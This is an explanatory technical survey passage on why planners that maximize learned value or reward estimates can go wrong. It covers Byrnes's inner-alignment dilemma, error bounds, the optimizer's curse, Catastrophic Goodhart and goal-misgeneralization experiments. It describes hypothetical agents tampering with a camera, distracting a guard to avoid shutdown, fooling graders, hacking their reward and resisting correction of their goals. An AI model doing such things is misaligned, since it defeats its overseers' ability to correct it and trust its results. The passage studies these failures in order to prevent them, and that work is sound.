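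The argument depends on several assumptions. The robot must give the camera hypothesis more than a negligible probability. It must also take into account what it would learn from a trial. A search that treats its learned networks as fixed, like MuZero's, does not do this. Finally, the trial must put little future reward at risk. If a guard would see the photograph and switch the robot off for good, the trial could bring at most one day's reward of 100, and the robot would do better to make diamonds for 100 days. A more capable robot might find a way to distract the guard, so this protection depends on the robot remaining less capable than the people who supervise it.

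The robot in this example starts out uncertain about what its reward measures. It tampers to find out, not because it had a goal of tampering from the start. As with the clean and shiny plates, only data in which the camera shows something different from what is in the vault could settle the question before the robot tampers.

### The dispute over aiming at high evaluations

Some alignment researchers object to any design in which an agent aims at high evaluations of its plans, even if nobody can tamper with the evaluator. In these designs, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. The grader can be hypothetical, such as the judgement a wise person would reach after a year of thought. Such a grader has no sensors to tamper with, but an actor that aims for the highest score will still look for plans that would mislead the wise person.

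Two pupils illustrate the objection. One cares about working hard, and he will probably do so even if his idea of hard work differs a little from his mother's. The other cares about having plans that his mother would judge to be hard-working. Any plan that would fool her serves his purpose, and he finds more of these as he gets cleverer. A designer who builds an agent like the second pupil has to make the grader good enough to resist the agent's attempts to fool it. The objectors think it is wasteful as well as dangerous to build one part of a system to deceive another.

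They don't claim that picking the highest score is always unsafe. A grader that gives 1 to a single approved plan and 0 to everything else is impossible to fool. But a planner using that grader can only return a plan its designers already knew, and people want capable planners to find plans they could not have thought of themselves.

The objectors propose instead an agent whose values guide its search for plans but are not what the search maximizes. They think of a value as a large collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A woman who likes sweets may reach for one when she sees it, or plan a trip to the shop when she is hungry. If she lost one of these habits, she would still like sweets. Her values don't have to score every conceivable plan correctly, because she never searches all conceivable plans for the highest-scoring one.

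An agent that can reason about its own thinking could also predict that an unrestricted search for the best-looking plan would find plans that only look good. Those plans would produce few diamonds, so an agent that values diamonds would choose not to run the search, though it could still pick a bad plan by mistake.

Critics of this alternative reply that developers can instil the wrong values. Suppose the robot holds up a photograph of diamonds, and the developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The robot may come to value photographs, or it may learn to value pretty, transparent stones and later fill warehouses with quartz. A wrong value does great harm because the robot uses all of its abilities to pursue it, whereas losing one habit out of thousands does little harm.

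Much of the disagreement arises because one side takes the robot's point of view and the other takes its designers'. The robot that values quartz has found an excellent plan by its own values, and it is not trying to fool anyone. Its designers see a robot that has searched for plans that score well on its values and badly on theirs, just as they would if it had exploited a grader. The objectors answer that designs with a grader also have this problem, since the developers may train the wrong grader, and have the added problem that the actor tries to fool the grader.

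Comparing only a few plans doesn't make an agent safe either. If training has made the agent's plan generator produce plans that score well, much of the selection happens before the agent compares anything.

Critics also think the objection assumes a weak grader. If a grader is given only an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, it can't determine what the sequence is for. If it is also given the reasoning behind the plan, it may detect a deception and reject the plan. It could also reject plans that would make the actor more capable without improving the grader. And it only has to evaluate correctly the plans that the actor can find, not every possible plan.

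That requirement can still be severe. The grader must score some honest plan higher than every deceptive plan the actor can find. For example, suppose the actor can find 1,000 deceptive plans and the grader correctly gives 999 of them a score of 0. If the grader gives the last one 100 and the best honest plan 90, the actor picks the deceptive plan. A grader that examines the actor's reasoning might make no such mistake, but this has to be shown for each actor, and again whenever the actor improves.

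The two positions look more alike in code than in words. In a rough program for the objectors' alternative, the agent starts with an empty plan and samples five changes to it. It accepts the first change that raises the number of diamonds its world model predicts, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Critics point out that this agent also works to increase a score. If it instead used its world model to predict the diamond grader's output, it would follow the reading rule rather than the outcome rule, and would be the kind of agent the objectors reject.

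The objectors think the agents would differ in more than that one line. An agent trained to get high outputs from a grader will have learned to generate plans about the grader, such as studying how it works, while one trained to collect diamonds will mostly generate plans about diamonds. This is plausible, but safety would then depend on what each agent was rewarded for, so the critics' question of how developers can instil the right values remains.

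The objectors' claim that values don't have to withstand search offers little reassurance about today's planners, because it assumes an agent that can foresee its own errors and limit its search accordingly. AlphaZero and MuZero have no step that checks whether their network is likely to be wrong about the best line, so their estimates do have to withstand search. The objectors are right, however, that an agent that pursues the grader's output has a problem that a more accurate model of diamonds will not solve.

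### Byrnes's dilemma

In the diamond example, the outcome rule protects against tampering because the estimator scores plan B at 0, but further training can change that score. Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, describes the resulting dilemma for a hypothetical agent modelled on the brain, with a reward function written by programmers and a learned value function that scores its plans.

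Byrnes calls such an agent outer-aligned if the reward function gives high rewards when the agent does what its designer intended, and inner-aligned if the value function correctly predicts the reward each plan will bring. If the value function doesn't become accurate, the agent is inner-misaligned by definition. If it becomes perfectly accurate, it will give an enormous value to a plan to hack the reward function and set the reward to infinity, and the agent will carry out that plan.

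A value function that rates each situation by the reward signal that arrives fits every possible history of rewards, so that history can't rule it out. Byrnes gives a related example in which the data look the same whether an agent is punished for lying or for getting caught.

Suppose the camera in the diamond example also sets the robot's reward, so that plan B really brings 100 and plan C brings 50. Now and then, dirt on the lens causes the same fault as plan B while the vault is empty, and the robot receives a reward of 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first accident raises the estimate for an empty vault with a blinded camera from 0 to 10, and the second raises it to 19. After the seventh, the estimate is 52, above the 50 for glass gems, so the planner starts to blind the camera on purpose.

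The robot follows the outcome rule throughout. Its planning never uses predictions of the estimator's future output, and each update corrects an error in predicting reward. The outcome rule therefore removes the motive to tamper only while the estimator gives tampering a low score.

Real value functions will fall between the two sides of the dilemma. Byrnes expects them to be least reliable about new ideas, and for most agents a plan to hack the reward function would be a new idea. The robot might therefore overrate one way of tampering and underrate another that would bring it more reward, and developers can't assume the errors will make tampering less likely.

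Byrnes's proposed solution is to judge updates to the value function by the designer's intention instead of by how accurately they predict reward. The value function contains an estimate of which plans are good. Byrnes calls an update good if it brings this estimate closer to what the designer intends, and bad if it moves the estimate further away. An update that makes the agent favour secretly hacking its reward improves inner alignment, because it leads to better predictions, but Byrnes still counts it as bad. By this standard, the developers in the example should block the first update after dirt gets on the lens.

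This removes the contradiction, because a value function can now be wrong about reward and still right by the designer's standard. But it also makes bad updates harder for developers to recognize. They can't rely on the error in predicted reward, which training computes automatically, and they have no numerical measure of the designer's intention. If they had one, they could have used it as the reward.

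Byrnes does not claim to have a solution, but he thinks interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents, is promising because it could let developers compare the agent's goals directly with the designer's intentions. In the robot's case, developers would check whether the estimate responds to the contents of the vault or to the camera's signal. In a later comment on his post, he suggests that developers who want an advanced agent to pursue a particular aim should use such methods instead of a well-chosen reward function, or at least alongside one.

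An agent might also block bad updates itself. A robot that values diamonds could foresee that more days with a dirty lens would change what it values, and clean the lens to prevent this. But the same foresight would give a robot that values glass gems a reason to block the developers' correction. Byrnes expects that many kinds of goals would lead an agent to resist changes to its goals. The important exception is an agent that wants to do what people want it to do. Such an agent would accept a correction if people wanted to make one.

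Developers can't begin with such an agent, because the value function starts out random and only becomes useful through updates. In Byrnes's account, safety early in training depends on the agent not being capable enough to interfere with its updates. He considers it unrealistic to make interference impossible for a highly capable agent, so the agent must understand and endorse the update process before it becomes able to interfere.

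## Mathematical results on maximizing an imperfect estimate

A planner with a wrong estimate may lose almost no reward or almost all of it. The loss depends on how large the errors are, how far ahead the planner searches and how many plans it compares.

### Search depth and errors in the score

A plan's score adds up H discounted rewards and a value estimate for the state where the simulation stops. Suppose the planner's model predicts every state correctly, each reward is wrong by at most e_r, and each value estimate is wrong by at most e_v. The reward errors add up along the plan, and discounting shrinks the value error, so

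error in a plan's score ≤ e_r · (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) + γ^H · e_v

The table gives this bound for γ = 0.99 and e_v = 10.

| Search depth H | Exact reward (e_r = 0) | Learned reward (e_r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 6.05 | 10 |
| 500 | 0.066 | 10 |

With exact reward, deeper search makes the objective depend less on the estimate and more on the reward, and by depth 500 almost none of the estimate's error is left. With e_r = 0.1, the bound stays at 10, because an error of 0.1 at every step forever also adds up to 10 after discounting. Deeper search then only replaces an error in value with an equal error in reward. It lowers the bound only if e_r is smaller than (1 − γ) · e_v.

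In the exact-reward column, the effect of a value error shrinks with search depth because of discounting. In an undiscounted game such as AlphaZero's chess, the error keeps its full size unless the search reaches the end of the game.

### From a wrong score to lost reward

An error in a score costs reward only if it changes the planner's choice, but the planner chooses many times. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bounded the total loss for a planner that looks one step ahead, slightly improving on a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas. If every value estimate is within ε of the highest return any policy could get from that state, the planner's return falls short of the best possible by at most

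2γε / (1 − γ)

The factor of 2 covers the case where the planner underrates the best action by ε and overrates a worse one by ε. Dividing by 1 − γ allows for such a mistake at every later step. If the rewards are also wrong by up to α, the numerator becomes 2γε + 2α.

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the bound is 1,980. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. It guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if the estimate is correct to within about 0.05 in every state. Singh and Yee point out that a policy can also fail completely with only a small loss. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps away is worth only 0.00003 now, so a robot that never sets out loses almost nothing.

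*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Bertsekas's extension to deeper search, in which each level of search shrinks the value error by another factor of γ. Combined with Singh and Yee's formula, this implies that a planner that searches H steps ahead and replans after every action loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the bound on the score error.

Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more favourable formula. If the model is correct, it multiplies the score error by 2/(1 − γ^H) instead. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) restates a similar bound. The proof works for a planner that carries out all H steps of a plan before it plans again. With the same numbers as before, the two bounds on lost return are:

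| Planner | Search depth | Exact reward | Learned reward (e_r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans again after every action | 50 | 1,210 | 2,000 |
| Plans again after every action | 500 | 13 | 2,000 |
| Carries out the whole plan first | 50 | 31 | 51 |
| Carries out the whole plan first | 500 | 0.13 | 20 |

Deeper search therefore helps the second planner even if its reward is learned, but it can't bring the bound below 2e_r/(1 − γ), which is 20 here.

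The bounds differ because a planner that replans after every step can put off a task forever. Suppose a robot at the sink holds a clean plate. It takes one step to walk to the cupboard and another to put the plate away, which brings a reward of 15 and ends the task. Let γ = 0.9 and H = 2. The critic's estimate is 16 for standing at the cupboard, where the true value is 15, and −1 for the finished task, where the true value is 0. Its other estimates are correct. Walking to the cupboard immediately and putting the plate away scores 0.9 × 15 − 0.81 × 1 = 12.69. Waiting one step and then walking scores 0.81 × 16 = 12.96. The robot therefore waits, replans, gets the same scores and waits again. It never collects the available return of 13.5, although no estimate is off by more than 1. If it carried out its whole plan before replanning, it would reach the cupboard after two steps and lose only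 1.35 through the delay.

According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long enough search will in principle find the optimal policy however wrong the value estimate is, if there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1. Suppose the best action is always better than the others by at least 1. With exact reward and the numbers above, a search of 299 steps makes the errors too small to change which action ranks first. With e_r = 0.1, no search depth guarantees this. Even with exact reward, no planner could check every 299-step plan.

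All these figures assume a correct model of the world. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that errors in a learned model do more harm as the search gets deeper. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by a total of 0.01 at each step. By their formula, the model error contributes at most 0.5 to the error in a plan's score at depth 1 and at most 25 at depth 50. Over the same range, the contribution of the value error falls only from 9.9 to 6.05, so the deeper search has the worse guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest blending in the value estimate at every step of the plan and relying on it more as it improves.

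### Why maximizing selects errors

These bounds limit how large an error can be, but they don't describe which errors end up in the chosen plan. If two plans are equally good, the planner picks the one its critic overrates.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect in a simple case. There are n equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. Each error is zero on average, but the highest estimate is too high by an average of

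ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is because n random points on a line from −ε to ε divide it, on average, into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest point is on average one gap, or 2ε/(n + 1), below the top. The average overestimate is 0.33ε for two actions, 0.82ε for ten and 0.98ε for a hundred. If the planner uses the estimate for the next state, discounting multiplies these figures by γ.

The overestimation is largest when all actions are equally good, and it disappears when one action is so much better than the others that errors can't change which one ranks highest. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expect more overestimation in robot navigation, where many small movements lead to nearly the same place, than in games, which often have few good moves.

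Picking an overrated action from equally good ones does no harm until training reuses the inflated estimate. Thrun and Schwartz studied Q-learning, in which the critic scores each action in each state and updates toward the reward plus the discounted highest estimate for the next state. Each update can therefore pass an overestimate back to the previous state. If the only reward is 1 at the end of a 60-step path, the values of the first two states differ by at most about 0.006, whatever the discount factor. An overestimate slightly larger than that difference can make the agent prefer the wrong state. They calculated that, with five actions per state, the errors would have to stay below 0.0094 for learning to succeed. In their robot simulation, some networks overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

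Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average. If a company gets unbiased forecasts for ten projects and funds the one with the highest forecast, it should expect that project to return less than forecast.

Double Q-learning partly corrects overestimation by using one critic to pick the action and another to estimate its value. If the two critics' errors are independent, the second does not tend to overrate the first one's choice. For ten equally good actions with errors of up to 1, the average overestimate falls from 0.82 to zero. If the actions differ in value, the method tends to underestimate the best one, because the first critic sometimes picks a worse action. Two critics that learn from similar data may also share their errors. If both give high scores to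 shiny plates, both will overrate a dirty plate that shines because it is wet.

Another remedy is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from uncertain estimates. Suppose plan A has an estimate of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and plan B has an estimate of 12 with an uncertainty of 5. After subtracting the uncertainty, the planner compares 9 with 7 and picks A. Developers often measure uncertainty by how much several critics disagree, which again does not detect errors they share. A pessimistic planner will also pass up unfamiliar plans that really are better.

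### How much of a winning score is real

Maximizing can still pick a good plan despite the overestimate. Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans and the errors in their estimates are all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 4.6 on average. Since true value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen plan has an average true value of about 2.3. The average would be 0 for a plan picked at random and about 3.2 for a plan picked using perfect estimates.

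If the planner compares a million plans instead, the winner's true value and its error both rise to about 3.4. Comparing more plans therefore increases both the true value of the chosen plan and the amount by which the planner overestimates it.

A planner that knows these distributions can correct for the error by halving every score. This doesn't change which plan scores highest, because every score is equally uncertain. If some scores are more uncertain than others, the correction can change which plan the planner chooses. For example, a score of 5 with a standard error of 3 shrinks to 0.5, and a score of 4 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 2.

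Whether picking options with high estimates yields high true value depends on how often extreme errors occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a planner that picks at random among all options that score above a threshold, assuming that error and true value are independent. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the picked option rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and much heavier than that of true value, the average eventually falls back toward that of an option picked at random from all options.

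For example, suppose true value is normal as before, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Options that score over 20 then have an average true value of about 0.15, and those that score over 100 have an average of about 0.03, because nearly all of these options have an ordinary true value and a huge error. With normal errors, options that score over 20 have an average true value of about 10.

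Keeping the system close to familiar behaviour may not help either. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy's average score can rise without limit while this divergence stays near zero, if the policy very rarely gives an answer with an extreme score. In the example above, giving an answer that scores over 1,000 in one of every 100 tries adds about 10 to the average, at a divergence of about 0.15. Giving an answer that scores over a million in one of every 100,000 tries also adds about 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003.

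Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This eases the concern about heavy tails, but error and true value are probably not independent in practice. They think this dependence may explain the overoptimization that others have measured in language models.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much it matters whether errors are independent of true value. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other plans the estimate is exact. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. To score over 10, a plan outside that range needs a true value over 10, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^23. A plan with a true value of 1 needs an error over 9, which has a chance of about 3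 in a million. Almost all plans that score over 10 therefore have true values between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of plans above the threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because plans with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops increasing the average true value.

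### When a critic has to converge

All these problems would disappear if the critic's errors did. Those who expect planners to end up pursuing reward appeal to theorems that guarantee this, and the standard ones for learning from experience require the following:

- The critic has a separate table entry for each state, or for each action in each state.
- The agent visits every entry again and again, without end.
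- The learning rate shrinks, but slowly. The rates must add up to infinity and their squares to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- The rewards stay within fixed limits, and the rules of the environment don't change.

The first two conditions fail almost everywhere outside small problems. A camera with only 100 pixels, each black or white, can produce about 10^30 different images, so a robot will never see most of them. A network can generalize from the images the robot has seen, but it then no longer has a separate entry for each image. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz knew of only one convergence proof for a method that generalizes, and it covered a narrow class of control problems. Engineers also often keep the learning rate constant so that the critic can adapt to change, but chance events then keep moving its estimates.

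Even a critic that converges may learn only the values of one policy. A planner that uses these values will do at least as well as that policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, but not necessarily as well as possible. Training can then fit a new critic to the improved behaviour and repeat the process. If the critic's error is ε in every round, the eventual loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², a bound that *TD-M(PC)$^2$* restates. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound is 19,800 times ε.

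### Low training error and high regret

Developers can't check a critic in every state, so they measure its average error on data. The bounds above depend on a limit on the largest error, which an average doesn't provide.

Suppose the training data contain a million plans, all equally often. A reward model scores every plan correctly except one, which it scores at 11 although it is worth 0. The best plan is worth 10. The average error is 0.000011, which would look excellent in testing, but a planner that searches all million plans picks the worthless one. Its regret, the difference between the best available return and the one it gets, is 10, the full value of the best plan.

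A low enough average error does rule this out if the data include every plan. If the rarest plan makes up a fraction p of the data and the average error is η, regret can't exceed η/p. To guarantee regret below 1 in this example, the average error would have to be below one in a million. If a plan never occurs in the data, p is zero, and even an average error of zero doesn't limit regret.

### Confusing means with ends

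A reward model can also fit its data perfectly and still mislead a planner everywhere. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward models that mix up reward with value, and so treat the means to a reward as partly good in themselves. They write the learned reward, apart from its scale and starting point, as

learned reward = (1 − β) · true reward + β · value

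where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion.

The example has three states (the common state, the means and the end) and two actions ("move" and "stay"). In the common state, "move" leads to the means with a small probability ε and otherwise does nothing. From the means, "move" leads to the end, and from there the agent returns to the common state. "Stay" keeps the agent in the common state or at the means. True rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the means and a large M at the end.

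For ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the numbers work out as follows, with value measured relative to the common state:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| End | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The best policy always moves. It spends 98 per cent of its time in the common state and earns an average true reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or 0.97 per step. Its average learned reward is 1.02. A policy that stays at the means earns a learned reward of 3.90 per step, so a planner that maximizes the learned reward stays there. Its average true reward is −1, the lowest possible. The learned reward for the end is almost exactly right and far higher than for the means. Maximizing it fails because the agent can reach the end only rarely but can stay at the means forever. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 makes the planner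 stay at the means.

The ordinary plan score doesn't have this problem if its reward and value are exact, because it counts value only once, at the end of the plan. From the means, staying for one step scores −1 + 97.06 = 96.06 and moving scores −1 + 99.03 = 98.03, so the planner moves. Summing value along the plan, as *Value Summation* proposes, can bring the problem back even with a perfect critic. Over ten steps without discounting, staying at the means would collect 97.06 ten times, while moving on would collect 99.03 once and then probably nothing.

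This kind of confusion can come from how developers learn rewards from people. In a common method, developers show a person two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward model on the assumption that the person compares the rewards within each clip. But people also consider what the behaviour is likely to lead to after the clip ends. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. A person will prefer a clip in which the robot approaches the treasure to one in which it walks away, even though neither clip contains any reward.

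Marklund and colleagues study the case where each comparison covers a single step from the same starting state, and people judge by reward plus the true value of where the step leads. They prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals value plus a constant. This reward model predicts people's choices perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not improve it. In the three-state example, it leads to the worst possible behaviour when M exceeds about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is instead a mixture of reward and value.

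Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Agents trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because the reward model gave them reward for being close to success.

The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and learned rewards in practice are unlikely to fit the formula exactly. Marklund and colleagues expect problems when the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can often visit states with high value and below-average reward. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient practices resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. Cured patients leave, so a therapist that earns reward for each short success could earn the most by repeating the first exercise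 forever.

One possible fix is to change the assumption about how people choose. Van Roy describes a method that fits a reward function and a value function together, assuming that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state. The value function, instead of the reward function, can then account for the preference for approaching treasure. This helps only to the extent that the method separates reward from value accurately, and in the three-state example an error of a few per cent is too much.

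## Experiments on what critics and reward models learn

Researchers have found the same kind of error in a trained agent as in the invented example of the critic that scores plates by their shine. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a proxy always accompanied reward. They then separated the two and examined the policy and the critic in turn.

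### The CoinRun critic

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes. The actor and the critic shared the layers that process the image.

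When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it usually skipped the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin did affect the agent slightly, because the agent missed it less often than one that couldn't see coins would have.

One experiment compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The estimate was therefore far too high at the end of a level with no coin, where the agent has nothing to collect. Training the critic to predict returns had not prevented this error, because the wall at the end of the level predicted returns as well as the coin did during training.

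They also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This evidence is weaker, since the coin may still have had some influence and the maps were hard to interpret. Some seemed to show dangerous saws raising the critic's estimate.

The experimenters then replaced the end wall with one the character could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so a policy that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped there, or turned back after passing through. Instead, the agent walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to give high values to places next to the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust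 proxy", because the policy had learned from the critic's estimates.

A PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so the critic's high estimate for the wall had no effect on where this agent went. A planner that maximized the same estimate should stop at the wall and stay there, but the experiment included no planner, so this is an inference. It also depends on the critic's low estimates for the far side of the wall, which the critic was never trained on because the game ended at the coin during training. Another network with the same training might happen to give the far side a high value, and a planner that used it would continue past the wall.

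### What critics encode

The policy and the critic may have learned different proxies because their tasks require different information. In CoinRun, moving right is a good action almost anywhere in the level. The critic has to predict the return, which depends on how far away the coin is and how likely the character is to die on the way, so predicting it requires signs that the end of the level is near.

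*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes a clear case in Ninja, another of the 16 games with randomly generated levels in Procgen. Two levels open with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and the best action in both is to move right. A trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward of 10 at the end has a discounted value of 7.86 at the start of the short level and 6.05 at the start of the long one. The opening view doesn't show how long a level is, but the short level has a black background and the long one a blue background. A critic can therefore reduce its training error by giving black backgrounds a higher value.

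That apparently happened to an agent trained on 200 levels. Its critic gave the two openings different values, and its value estimate rose in almost a straight line during a level, as if the critic had memorized the number of steps left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. Agents trained on more levels scored better on new ones, even though their critics fitted the training returns less accurately. A developer who chose the critic with the lowest training error would therefore have chosen one that had memorized its levels.

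Raileanu and Fergus improved the policy by giving it a separate network, trained to predict how much better each action is than the policy's usual behaviour. This advantage depends less on the length of the level than value does. On new levels, the agent scored 162 on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100. Its critic still showed the straight-line pattern, but this no longer harmed the policy because the two didn't share layers. A planner gets its scores from the critic, however, so it would still use memorized estimates.

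*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in CoinRun. Two agents trained on only 100 levels finished more than 99.9 per cent of those levels but only 62 and 64 per cent of new ones. The critic's estimate rose smoothly toward the end of a level, and the features behind it responded to irrelevant background objects. Agents trained on 100,000 levels finished over 99 per cent of new levels.

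An agent trained on a new random level each time had a more sensible critic, whose estimates depended on coins, enemies and saws. Because the coin is the only reward, the estimate is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level. At one point it jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin. At another it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the crouching character looked like a saw. Each error lasted a single step and didn't change what the agent did. A planner would be more exposed to such errors, because if two plans were otherwise equal, a false coin in the last simulated image of one would make the planner choose it.

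Coins affected the estimates of the critic that Hilton and colleagues studied but made no significant difference to those of the critic that Langosco and colleagues tested. The two teams used different versions of the game and asked different questions. Hilton and colleagues traced which parts of ordinary images influenced the estimate, and the coin was in its usual place in those images. A critic can respond to a coin beside a wall without responding to one in the middle of a level.

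Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between actors and critics more generally in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained some agents on Procgen games with shared layers for the actor and critic, and others with separate networks. They then estimated how much information each network's internal features contained about various things. The table gives their results for PPO, as changes from the shared network.

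| Information in the features | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two images | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two images are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features contained more information about which level the agent was in, and the actor's contained less. Garcin and colleagues explain this with the example of a robot that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, the robot only has to detect whether each part is good or defective. To predict its return, it needs the number of parts still to come, which differs from level to level. Training a critic therefore encourages features that identify particular levels, and these features don't help on a new level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the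 critic's training dominates in a shared network, the shared features may predict value well but be poor for improving the policy.

A critic with its own network still influences the policy, because the actor learns from the critic's estimates. Garcin and colleagues found that this tends to steer the agent toward experiences that contain more of the information the critic is learning to extract. This bias usually lowered the agent's scores. Through it, the critic also partly determines the data later used to correct it.

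### Training on levels that separate the goal from the proxy

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and doing this in more levels helped further. They report this result for the policy and did not repeat their tests of the critic.

Other proxies were more persistent. In a maze game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the experimenters let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

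Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only one training level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 in average return. Training never finds the exact optimum, so it may stop at this policy.

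Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train on levels where the policy has high regret. An adversary, a procedure that searches for such levels, gives them to the agent. If the policy ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary selects them more often. They prove that a policy whose worst-case expected regret is within ε of the lowest possible also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes the agent can observe everything relevant about the level. It also requires the reward to be correct in the unusual levels, which may be where a designer's reward function is wrong.

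For the experiments, they built three small grid worlds and varied the share of training levels that separate the goal from the proxy between 0.001 and 10 per cent. They tested each policy only on levels of that kind. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random, needed the following shares to produce a policy that pursued the goal:

| World | Goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
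| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed at a share of 1 per cent, but every version of the adversary succeeded. The best version made small edits to levels and had access to the highest possible return for each one. It worked in all three worlds at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

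The highest possible return is usually impossible to compute outside such small worlds, so the experimenters also tried estimating regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level minus its current average there. This estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where the agent trained mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rare levels that separate goal from proxy had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the estimate missed much of the regret. The adversary that could edit levels did worse with this estimate than ordinary training, and apparently worse than a simpler adversary that could only replay levels. An adversary that maximizes estimated regret has the same weakness as a planner that maximizes estimated return, because a more flexible search can do more harm when the estimate is biased.

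Keys and Chests also shows a trained policy treating a means as an end. A key is useful only for opening a chest. In Langosco and colleagues' version, agents trained with fewer keys than chests. When they later played with twice as many keys as they needed, they collected every key before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys they already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

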